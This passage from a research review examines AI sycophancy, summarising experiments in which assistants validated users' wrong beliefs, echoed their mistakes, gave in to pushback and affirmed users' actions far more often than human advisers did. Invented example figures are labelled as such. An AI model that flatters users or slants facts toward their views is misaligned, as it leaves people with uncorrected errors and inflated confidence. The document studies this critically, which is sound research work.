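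Most of that difference comes from the tenant. The conversation would remove 15% of mistakes if only the tenant's response changed, and 24% if only the assistant's answers changed. But with the quiz teams' acceptance rates when neither agent had repeated the mistake, it would remove 57% of the unsure tenant's mistakes and 38% of the confident tenant's, and most of the difference would come from the assistant.

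Confidence itself therefore probably makes a mistake harder to correct, but the size of the effect is uncertain for both assistants and people. The evidence is clearer for assistants because researchers can keep a false claim the same and change only how sure the user sounds. The effect they find is limited and depends on the wording. The differences among people can be larger, but none of these studies raised people's confidence in the same wrong answer and then measured whether they accepted a correction.

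An assistant also receives only the words a user types. If the tenant grows more certain but keeps asking neutral questions, the assistant can't respond to that added certainty, so the feedback loop can strengthen only through the tenant's reaction to the assistant's answers.

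## Whether agreement makes joint decisions worse

People can make better decisions with a sycophantic assistant than they would alone, but still worse ones than they would with an impartial assistant. An experiment's findings therefore depend heavily on the comparison group.

Suppose 100 tenants each judge whether a deduction from their deposit is lawful, and 60 start with the right answer. The figures in this table are invented.

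| Whom the tenants consult | Mistakes corrected, of 40 | Right answers abandoned, of 60 | Final accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 60% | 66% |
| A sycophantic assistant | 10 | 1 | 69% | 82% |
| An impartial assistant | 24 | 3 | 81% | 83% |
| An assistant that always objects | 28 | 15 | 73% | 70% |

The sycophantic assistant raises accuracy by nine points compared with no assistant, but lowers it by 12 compared with the impartial one. Comparisons of confidence can also mislead. The sycophantic assistant seems to inflate confidence by 12 points compared with the assistant that always objects, and not at all compared with the impartial one. Yet its users are overconfident by 13 points, and the impartial assistant's users by only two.

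In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by about 0.23. These losses came mainly in decision tasks. Most of the tools in those experiments gave the same output whatever the user believed, so sycophancy can explain little of the shortfall. A likelier cause is that people misjudge when to follow advice, as they did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Sycophancy adds a separate loss because the AI sometimes agrees when disagreeing would have helped.

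### Novices with two chatbots

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two programs. Each sorted cases into two classes, such as people with high and low incomes, and contained four errors that the researchers had planted. Participants wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. They used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

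Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, listed the misconceptions in each participant's messages and passed the list to the chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the participant's ideas. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions on the list.

Participants using the less sycophantic chatbot closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's score. Those using the more sycophantic chatbot closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The results varied so widely that some participants must have made their program worse.

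Participants sent both chatbots a similar share of mistaken questions and acted on the advice about equally often, but the advice differed. One participant asked the more sycophantic chatbot about a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and sent several more messages trying to make the code run. Bo and colleagues call it over-reliance when someone asks a mistaken question, gets a confirming answer and makes an unhelpful change to the program. This pattern took up 47% of the working time with the more sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a chatbot that corrects people seldom gives a confirming answer. The program scores are better evidence because they don't depend on how the researchers classified the conversations.

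Before and after each session, participants also rated 12 statements about the program, from −100 for "certainly false" to 100 for "certainly true". Bo and colleagues scored these ratings so that confidence in a correct belief raised a participant's score and confidence in a wrong one lowered it. Among people who used chatbots less in daily life, the score after the session was about 22 points lower with the more sycophantic chatbot. The difference was much smaller among heavier users. The group of lighter users was small, since 15 of the 24 participants used chatbots daily. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots.

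The less sycophantic chatbot weakened people's wrong beliefs, while the more sycophantic one left them roughly the same, with no significant change in either direction. In this experiment, then, agreement seems to have done harm by leaving mistakes uncorrected. There is no clear sign that it made people surer of their mistakes, which would have to happen for the feedback loop to grow.

Seventeen of the 24 participants didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and on average they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. They did sense that their program had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, but some blamed their own questions for the difference. A user who explains a bad result this way has no reason to trust the chatbot less next time.

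Nobody in the experiment worked without a chatbot, so the 5% doesn't show that the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no help. The 49% probably overstates what an ordinary impartial assistant would achieve, because the one in the experiment received a list of the user's misconceptions from a model that knew the answers, and few assistants get that help. Participants were also encouraged to share their hypotheses with the chatbot, so the sycophantic chatbot had more mistakes to agree with.

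### Mistakes that return as advice

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tracked people's mistakes through a conversation with GPT-4o, which was not instructed to be agreeable. Sixty people with little chatbot experience worked on four imaginary survival situations. In each, they ranked items, discussed the ranking with the assistant and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored the top six items from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched an expert ranking, with most weight on the highest places.

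People whose first rankings were worse received worse advice. When a first ranking scored 0.10 lower, the advice scored about 0.05 lower. On average, 2.2 of the six items in a person's first ranking were not in the experts' top six. For each additional such item in the first ranking, the assistant's recommendations included about 0.25 more items from outside the experts' top six.

If the advice were independent, the person's first ranking wouldn't affect the assistant's. The two could still be related, because a situation with a surprising expert answer may mislead both the person and the assistant, and the analysis of advice quality didn't adjust for which situation people faced. Asking GPT-4o for its ranking before showing it the person's would have separated shared difficulty from deference. Koyuturk and colleagues also suggest that the assistant may repeat items simply because they already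 appear in the conversation, rather than to please the user. Either way, the user gets advice that contains their own mistake.

The researchers then looked at how many of a person's wrong items the assistant repeated. The final ranking scored about 0.09 lower when it repeated all of them than when it repeated none, a modest difference on a scale from 0 to 1. This correlation doesn't show that the repetition lowered the scores, because people who argued hard for their wrong items may have both led the assistant to repeat them and kept them in the final ranking.

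In the same data, two people whose first rankings differed by 0.10 ended up only about 0.04 apart on average. Chance variation in the first rankings would produce part of this narrowing, and nobody re-ranked the items without AI, so how much the assistant contributed is unknown. Still, people with poor first rankings didn't fall further behind on average, even though they received worse advice.

Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 people general tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. After these 32 people had their training, the assistant was less likely to put an item in the same wrong position as they had. The odds of it doing so fell by about three quarters relative to the change in the other group, which would turn a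 30% chance into about 10%.

However, the training did not reduce the number of wrong items the assistant repeated, and it had no detectable effect on final rankings. Moving a useless item from second place to fourth makes the advice look more independent but does not remove the mistake. Both groups had already heard about sycophancy in the first video, so the experiment measures only the added effect of the specific tips.

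### One-sided facts and certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that agreement can raise confidence, though its experiments measured attitudes instead of decisions. The first experiment had 1,083 American participants, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was instructed to validate the person's view in one group, was instructed to question it in another, and had no special instructions in the third. A fourth group, the control, chatted with GPT-4o about cats and dogs. This group received no AI advice on gun control, so it serves much the same purpose as a no-AI comparison.

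Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that people who talked to the validating chatbot became 2.7 percentage points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain, compared with the control group. The questioning chatbot made people 2.3 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

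Nearly half of the five-point gap in extremity between the validating and questioning chatbots came from the questioning chatbot. Without the control group, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to sycophancy. The experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues had no such control group, so they can't separate the two effects.

A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the work to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated the effects of selective evidence and validation. Chatbots supported or challenged people's views, either with facts or without them. People who heard support ended up more extreme than people who heard a challenge, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues therefore attribute the rise in certainty to one-sided facts and not to validation.

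An assistant could therefore stop flattering people and still make them overconfident. It would no longer compliment the tenant on knowing their rights, but it would still mention only ordinary wear. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from supporting facts raising certainty and how much from opposing facts lowering it. It is consistent with the first view's models, in which slanted evidence misleads people even without praise.

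Political attitudes have no correct answer, so greater certainty about gun control isn't necessarily overconfidence. The study's self-ratings are better evidence of overconfidence. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, and a brief political chat is unlikely to make anyone more intelligent, so the higher ratings probably reflect a more flattering view of the same abilities.

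People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is evidence against the view that users allow for a chatbot's bias, since they can hardly correct for one they don't see. But these chatbots had instructions to validate users, so the result is weaker evidence about default assistants, whose bias is milder.

### Whether people overrate their work with AI

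Research on self-assessment examines how accurately people who use AI, agreeable or not, judge their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), they gained about three points from the AI but overestimated their scores by about four. Aalto University's statement on the published study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, also reports that people performed better but overestimated how well they did.

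*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a contrasting result. In its experiment, 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group did better than it predicted. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and people who had used AI with no extra support underestimated theirs by 0.53. The AI users judged themselves more generously, as Fernandes and colleagues would expect, but the groups didn't differ significantly.

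The researchers also measured the chance that a person is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one. A chance of 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones. The chance was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with AI, again with no significant difference between groups.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether AI users overrate themselves, but they measured different judgements. Fernandes and colleagues asked people about problems they had solved with AI, where it is hard to tell one's own contribution from the assistant's. In the later experiment, people predicted a test score. Someone might overrate finished joint work and still be realistic about how they will do on the next test.

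Neither study varied how agreeable the AI was, and overrating doesn't require sycophancy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes two other causes. Quick, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, and people may credit themselves with knowledge that came from the machine. An impartial assistant could have both effects. So when people become more confident after using a default assistant, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, agreement may not explain all of the increase.

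### Where the findings conflict

The next table sorts the results by what the researchers compared. "SD" means standard deviations. The table leaves out the survival-ranking study because it had only one kind of assistant and no group without AI.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration or self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant against no AI advice | Errors smaller by 0.12 SD (Conlon and Schwardmann); about 3 points gained on 20 problems (Fernandes and colleagues) | Certainty higher by 0.16 SD on tasks with a correct answer (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Scores overestimated by about 4 points (Fernandes and colleagues); no significant difference in predictions (*Designing Against Deskilling*) |
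| Assistant instructed to be sycophantic against no AI advice | Errors smaller by 0.04 to 0.10 SD, depending on the analysis (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Certainty higher by 0.17 SD on tasks with a correct answer (Conlon and Schwardmann) and by 4.0 points on gun control (Rathje and colleagues) | Higher self-ratings on desirable traits (Rathje and colleagues) |
| Default or sycophantic assistant against a critical or corrective one | 5% against 49% of possible repairs (Bo and colleagues); no significant difference in the quality of emails (Naveed and Fain) | People surer that they were in the right (Cheng and colleagues); default assistant less likely to lower confidence (Naveed and Fain) | Confidence less in line with the facts (Bo and colleagues) |
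| Default assistant against independent examples | 5.9% against 29.5% found the rule (Batista and Griffiths) | Up 5 points against down 57 (Batista and Griffiths) | Confidence rose although few were right (Batista and Griffiths) |

Conlon and Schwardmann compare a default assistant with no assistant, while Bo and colleagues compare a strongly sycophantic assistant with an unusually well-informed corrective one. Because the comparisons differ, their accuracy results could both hold in the same population, as they do among the invented tenants, even though they look opposed.

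The results of the political experiments and the 30 decision tasks are also more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, the default assistant did not push people towards extremes, but an assistant instructed to be sycophantic left people surer than those who had no advice. The researchers disagree mainly about which of these assistants better represents what people will use.

The calibration column is the weakest part of the evidence because its entries measure different things: estimated scores, self-ratings and the strength of particular beliefs. None of these experiments measured, both without AI and with a sycophantic assistant, whether people who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. The number-rule experiment comes close, but it had no group that worked without AI.

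The results conflict more sharply on what a critical assistant adds. Critical assistants made a large difference to the novices' programs but no detectable difference to the emails that 198 people revised in Naveed and Fain's study. The language model that graded the emails used a scale from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, which could have hidden a small effect. The tasks also differed in how many mistakes there were to correct.

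A formula shows how much this could matter. Let f be the share of people who start with a wrong answer, c the share of those mistakes that the conversation corrects, and b the share of right answers that people abandon because of it. The assistant then changes accuracy by

fc − (1 − f)b

A sycophantic assistant corrects a smaller share of people's mistakes (c) than an impartial one, which makes joint decisions worse, but it also leads people to abandon fewer of their right answers (b), which makes them better. In the invented example, the impartial assistant corrects 60% of mistakes and leads people to abandon 5% of their right answers, compared with 25% and about 2% for the sycophantic one. If 40% of tenants start out wrong, final accuracy is 12 points higher with the impartial assistant. At the same rates, the difference would be 27 points if 80% started out wrong, but only half a point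 if 10% did, which few experiments could detect.

Someone emailing a complaint about the wrong headphones, one of Naveed and Fain's tasks, may have few false beliefs for an assistant to endorse, while a novice guessing why a program fails has many. This difference could explain the two results, though neither study tested it. If it does, agreement worsens decisions most on the questions people usually get wrong. Assistants may also disagree with users least on those questions, since Seo and colleagues found the most deference on the hardest science questions.

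## Whether people trust and choose the assistant that agrees

The feedback loop would soon stop if people left assistants that didn't correct their mistakes. It can continue past a single conversation only if people approve of the assistant that agrees with them. Approval can take the form of trust, which people report on questionnaires, reliance, which shows in their decisions, or product choice, which shows in which assistant they open next. A tenant might distrust a chatbot, follow its advice anyway and then switch to another one.

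### How often assistants side with the user

Cheng and colleagues report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. The researchers collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Of the replies that took a clear stance, 39% of those from human advisers approved of what the user had done or planned. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, according to tables in the researchers' preprint. The gap is therefore 48 points, and the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

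The overall figure of 49 appears to be the average of this gap and two other numbers. One is 51%, the share of 2,000 Reddit posts on which the models sided with the poster. The posts came from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the forum had condemned the poster, so the human approval rate is zero by design. The other number is the models' 47% approval rate for statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, which had no human replies for comparison.

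The rates for advice requests and harmful actions leave out the majority of replies, which gave no clear verdict. Across all replies to the advice requests, the preprint's tables show that models explicitly approved in about 25% and explicitly disapproved in about 3%, compared with 12% and 19% for people. The largest relative difference was in how rarely the models told anyone they were wrong. However, the human replies may be unusually blunt, since nearly all came from Reddit, where the researchers mostly used the top-voted comment. The tests date from March to August 2025, and newer assistants may behave differently.

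### Approval compared with condemnation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts that the forum had condemned but GPT-4o had excused. They read an AI reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong, in either a warm or a machine-like tone. In the second, 801 people did the same task with only the machine-like replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

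The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after condemnation. All the scales ran up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, two tones | Imagined conflict, two source labels | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
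| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The first column seems to describe replies in the machine-like tone. Averaged over both tones, intention to use the assistant again rose by 0.54 points.

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a condemning reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

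Giving the reply a neutral, machine-like tone instead of a close friend's did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Tone alone also had no significant effect on how people rated the response's quality or on whether they intended to return. This suggests that people cared more about the verdict than about its wording.

Labelling the source as AI lowered trust but not influence. People who thought a person had written the reply rated the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher and were more willing to return. An approving reply affected people's sense of being right and their willingness to make amends about as much under either label. The warning banner tested by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also lowered trust without clearly changing influence.

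These experiments had no neutral assistant. In the live chats, one version was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts, so the second version condemned some people who had done little wrong. People may have preferred approval partly because they reasonably disliked unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to build because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral condition, the results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not whether they prefer it to a fair assessment.

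Participants also had trouble telling whether the assistant was impartial. After the live chats, 7% of those who had talked to the approving assistant spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had talked to the condemning one. The two versions had opposite instructions, and neither was judging the case on its merits.

### Ratings stop rising at the default

Naveed and Fain avoided the extreme comparison by including GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. They compared it with three other versions of the same model. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, a mildly sycophantic one to look for merit in the user's view and raise concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to put agreement ahead of the facts.

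The researchers had each version answer factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. A separate group of 200 people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. The table shows each version's accuracy under this pressure and how much higher people rated it than the accuracy-first version on five-point scales.

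| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test in which nobody argued with them, so the differences in accuracy come from giving in.

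The accuracy-first version scored clearly lower than the default on both ratings, and people trusted it 0.52 points less. But making the assistant more sycophantic than the default brought no significant gain in respect, satisfaction or trust, and the estimated effects on satisfaction were slightly negative. The scale could be part of the reason, because the default's average satisfaction was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

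The participants did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. They discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual test, so they had few obvious errors to notice. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so the accuracy-first version may have scored lower partly because of how it disagreed, even though it was instructed to be respectful. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is some evidence against this, since tone mattered little when the verdict was held constant. But that verdict was either "right" or "wrong", and tone may matter more when someone merely questions an argument.

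Hall and Hart (2026) found something similar for personal problems, according to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article about their experiment. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular default model. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

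People in that experiment could apparently sense that they had learned something from a conversation and still not want to repeat it. But Lee points out that feeling one has learned something doesn't prove that one made a better decision, and Hall and Hart did not measure decisions.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated a more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful than the default. In all three experiments with a default assistant, making it agree more gained little or nothing. In the two that also tested a more critical assistant, people liked the critical one less.

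### When agreement arouses suspicion

The levelling-off could occur simply because people recognise heavy flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) separated a chatbot's content from its tone. They had 224 people talk about self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either complimented the participant or kept a neutral tone.

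Participants found the chatbot that moved towards their opinion more authentic and trusted it more than the one that stayed balanced, as long as the tone was neutral. When the tone was complimentary, both effects reversed. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal, but wonder about the motive when agreement and praise come together.

The tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their estimates imply that approval raised trust in the assistant's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded machine-like and by almost nothing when it sounded like a close friend. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and a friendly tone isn't the same as a compliment, but the pattern is more credible because it appears in two experiments with different designs.

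Compliments made Sun and Wang's chatbots feel more like a social presence, which raised trust. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, validation made conversations enjoyable. But when praise comes with a convenient change of opinion, it can make an assistant harder to believe.

Sun and Wang's results are worrying for the feedback loop because they suggest that an assistant that stops flattering people might earn more trust, and so become more persuasive. The political experiments suggested that such an assistant can still make people overconfident by giving them one-sided facts.

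People may become suspicious of an assistant that praises and agrees with them only when they see it change its position. In Sun and Wang's example conversation, the chatbot first gives a balanced view of self-driving cars, then agrees completely with the user after the user expresses worries. A tenant who states a view in the first message doesn't see what the chatbot would have said otherwise, so there is no visible shift to distrust.

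### A choice among three assistants

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* directly tests which assistant people would pick. Ratings from people who have used only one assistant don't show this. In the paper's fifth study, 500 people described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with each of three unlabelled assistants. One agreed with them, one was neutral and one challenged their reasoning. The participants then chose the assistant they would most want to keep talking to.

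Participants chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, well above the one third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order in which people met the assistants clearly affected the choice. The split between the other two assistants can be worked out from the reported test statistic, which fits only if one got 125 votes and the other 102. It isn't clear which got more, but either way at least a fifth of the participants preferred to be challenged.

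When explaining their choice, people who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely than those who picked either of the others to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say that it was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

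In another study in the same paper, 391 people discussed a personal situation and then rated a sycophantic assistant about 0.5 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for emotional support and 0.7 higher for recognition of their strengths. But they rated the two about the same for practical information and new perspectives.

These comparisons include a neutral assistant, which the conflict experiments lacked, and people still preferred affirmation. Because models as released already lean towards the user, the researchers used a second model call to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. A default assistant would probably have been closer to the sycophantic one, so this preference need not contradict the finding that ratings stayed flat when sycophancy rose above the default.

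The setting also favoured affirmation. Everyone asked for advice on a personal situation, and each conversation lasted only three turns. Someone trying to find an error in a tax return might care less about being understood than these participants did, and more about being corrected.

### Thumbs-up in real conversations

Experiments measure opinions that don't reach AI developers, but *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, includes an analysis of ratings from real users. The researchers used AI classifiers to examine more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in worrying conversations with the share across all the rated conversations.

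The classifiers rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the assistant make moral judgements for them, or hand over a decision or action that should express their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got more thumbs-up than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had acted against their own values, or taken on a judgement that wasn't really theirs, got far fewer.

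Much of the split probably comes from what users knew when they gave their ratings. A person who has just accepted a conspiracy theory thinks they have learned something and is grateful. In the cases of harmful action, users had typically sent someone a message the assistant drafted and then returned to the conversation upset. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

However, the method partly explains the low ratings. The classifiers could recognise this kind of harm mainly when users expressed regret in the same conversation, and such users are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users who never discovered the harm, or never mentioned it to the assistant, don't appear in the group. The result therefore doesn't show that advice generally gets low ratings once it goes wrong.

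The higher ratings for risky conversations have a different weakness, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. People who ask about a painful relationship may be more likely to thank an assistant than people whose computer program has just failed, whatever the assistant says. The pattern held within every subject area, so topic is a less likely explanation. But people who seek reassurance about a topic may still give higher ratings than others who ask about it. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so it can't be tied to the moment when the assistant agreed.

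Disempowerment is also a wider category than sycophancy. Sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting users' beliefs, so that part of the analysis is directly relevant to the feedback loop. The risky actions mostly involved ready-made messages and decisions that users had requested, which an assistant can provide without agreeing with anything. The analysis supplements the experiments with evidence that, outside the laboratory, users who are being misled don't generally penalise the assistant for it.

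### What people say and what they do

Trust ratings are a poor guide to reliance. The source label changed how much people trusted a reply but not how much it influenced them, so a user can be sceptical in a survey and still be influenced by the reply. In Naveed and Fain's second study, people who revised emails with feedback from the accuracy-first version lengthened their drafts by about 15 words, compared with 7 to 9 words for the other versions. Only the difference from the mildly sycophantic version was significant, and a longer email isn't necessarily a better one, but the result suggests that people may do more with advice from an assistant that others found less satisfying.

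An older experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), found that sycophancy reduced both trust and reliance. In it, 100 people did a three-part task with either standard ChatGPT or a version customised to be sycophantic. People relied on the sycophantic version only 58% of the time, and their stated trust in it fell. The researchers had excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, including some whose sycophantic chatbot had started giving accurate answers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways by the end.

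Even so, the contrast with the conflict experiments makes sense, because agreement should reduce trust in an assistant most where users can check its answers quickly. When a chatbot sacrifices accuracy on a factual task, the user may notice the errors. In a quarrel between friends, the user cannot look up who was right, and agreement feels like good judgement. The tenant's question falls between these cases, because it has a legal answer but the tenant may not find it until the landlord replies.

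There is less evidence on product choice than on trust or reliance. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to use the assistant again, and participants in the three-way comparison named a favourite. None of these experiments recorded whether anyone came back by choice, paid for a subscription or abandoned a rival product. A half-point difference in stated intention could lead to a large difference in use, or none, once price, speed and habit also affect the decision. Training on user feedback, however, depends only on clicks, whether or not the people who click trust the assistant or return to it.

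### How strongly approval could drive the loop

People's choices among the three assistants give a rough estimate of how much training might increase agreement. If those choices followed developers' usual formula for reward models, the sycophantic style would score 0.8 units higher than the runner-up (the logarithm of 273/125) and 1.0 higher than the least popular (the logarithm of 273/102). At an optimisation strength of 1, an advantage of that size would raise agreement to between 48% and 53% in the earlier example of a model that agrees with a false claim in 30% of its answers.

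This calculation may be too pessimistic because it applies a preference about personal advice to a factual error. It also compares agreeable assistants with neutral or challenging ones. Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest that their advantage over a default assistant is close to zero. The same preferences could therefore push a blunt assistant strongly towards agreement but have little further effect once it is as agreeable as current defaults.

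If so, users' approval maintains sycophancy more than it increases it. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that companies have already set their assistants' agreement near the level users like best.

However, the flat ratings above the default come from short sessions with assistants that had been bluntly instructed to agree. Sun and Wang's results leave open the possibility that an assistant could win users' approval less visibly, by keeping a neutral tone while gradually becoming more selective with its facts. Users might keep rewarding that even after they had tired of praise.

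Averages can also hide a loop that affects only some users. Just over half of the people in the three-way comparison wanted the agreeable assistant. If products give each person the style they prefer, those who most enjoy agreement will get the most of it, even though average demand for sycophancy stays level. That would matter most if they were also the most overconfident.

It is unknown whether the effect of approval on trust and intention to return depends on how convinced people were before the conversation began. Cheng and colleagues checked whether personality, demographics, AI use or attitudes to AI changed this effect and found no significant differences, but they don't report the same check for initial conviction. Naveed and Fain recorded initial conviction but don't report the check either.

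## Whether errors and confidence grow with repeated use

Users can keep approving of an agreeable assistant without becoming more mistaken or more confident. Even if each use adds to their errors or confidence, the total levels off if the additions shrink quickly enough. The clearest measurements of growth over repeated use come from a simple visual task that involved no conversation with the AI.

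### A small bias that grew between people and a network

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

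The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, half of which were more sad. The network classified 65% as more sad. It exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If people call a hard-to-read group sad 53 times out of 100, a network that always gives the most likely answer will call every such group sad. A network trained on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", classified every group as more sad. When the researchers trained a network on correct answers with only 3% of them switched, its bias stayed at three percentage points.

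Another 50 people then practised the task alone, answering "more sad" about 50% of the time. Next, they judged 300 groups with the network. For each group they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

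Human partners produced no such growth. When people took the network's place and learned from the original answers, they answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not reliably more than the original 53%. The next group of participants saw these people's answers and continued to answer "more sad" close to 51% of the time throughout.

Labeling answers as an AI's also made them more influential. Participants changed their minds after 11% of disagreements with another person, but after 32% when the researchers presented that person's answers as an AI's. But in the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label didn't change how much a reply influenced people, perhaps because people expect a computer to be better at averaging faces than at judging a quarrel.

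In one task, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's estimates by 5 points on average over five blocks of trials, while an algorithm that was always right reduced their errors by 3.6 points. Both effects grew with repeated use. People underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

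These experiments demonstrate a feedback loop driven by shared bias rather than by an AI deferring to its users. The network gave the same answer whatever the participant had just said, and it biased everyone in the same direction. A sycophantic assistant would instead agree with each user, so someone who leaned towards "happy" would get "happy" as the answer. The loop also ran only once, because nobody retrained the network on the new participants' answers. Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether the bias lasted after the session.

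One of their results does bear on sycophancy. People who worked alone changed about 4% of their answers when they had the chance, while people whose answer matched the network's changed only 0.3%. Agreement seems to have made people less likely to reconsider their answers, and reconsidering is one way to catch a mistake without help.

### Interests that run away

Recommender systems choose videos, news or products for each user, so they adapt to individuals in a way that the face network did not. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when a user's interests and such a system can drive each other to extremes. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest in an item changes each time the system shows it:

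μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here μₜ is the interest at step t, with negative values meaning dislike, k measures how strongly current interest affects its next change, and b is a constant added at each step. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, −b/k is a tipping point. With k = 0.1 and b = −0.2, the tipping point is 2. An interest of 2.5 rises to 2.55 at the next step and keeps growing, while an interest of 1.5 falls to 1.45 and keeps falling.

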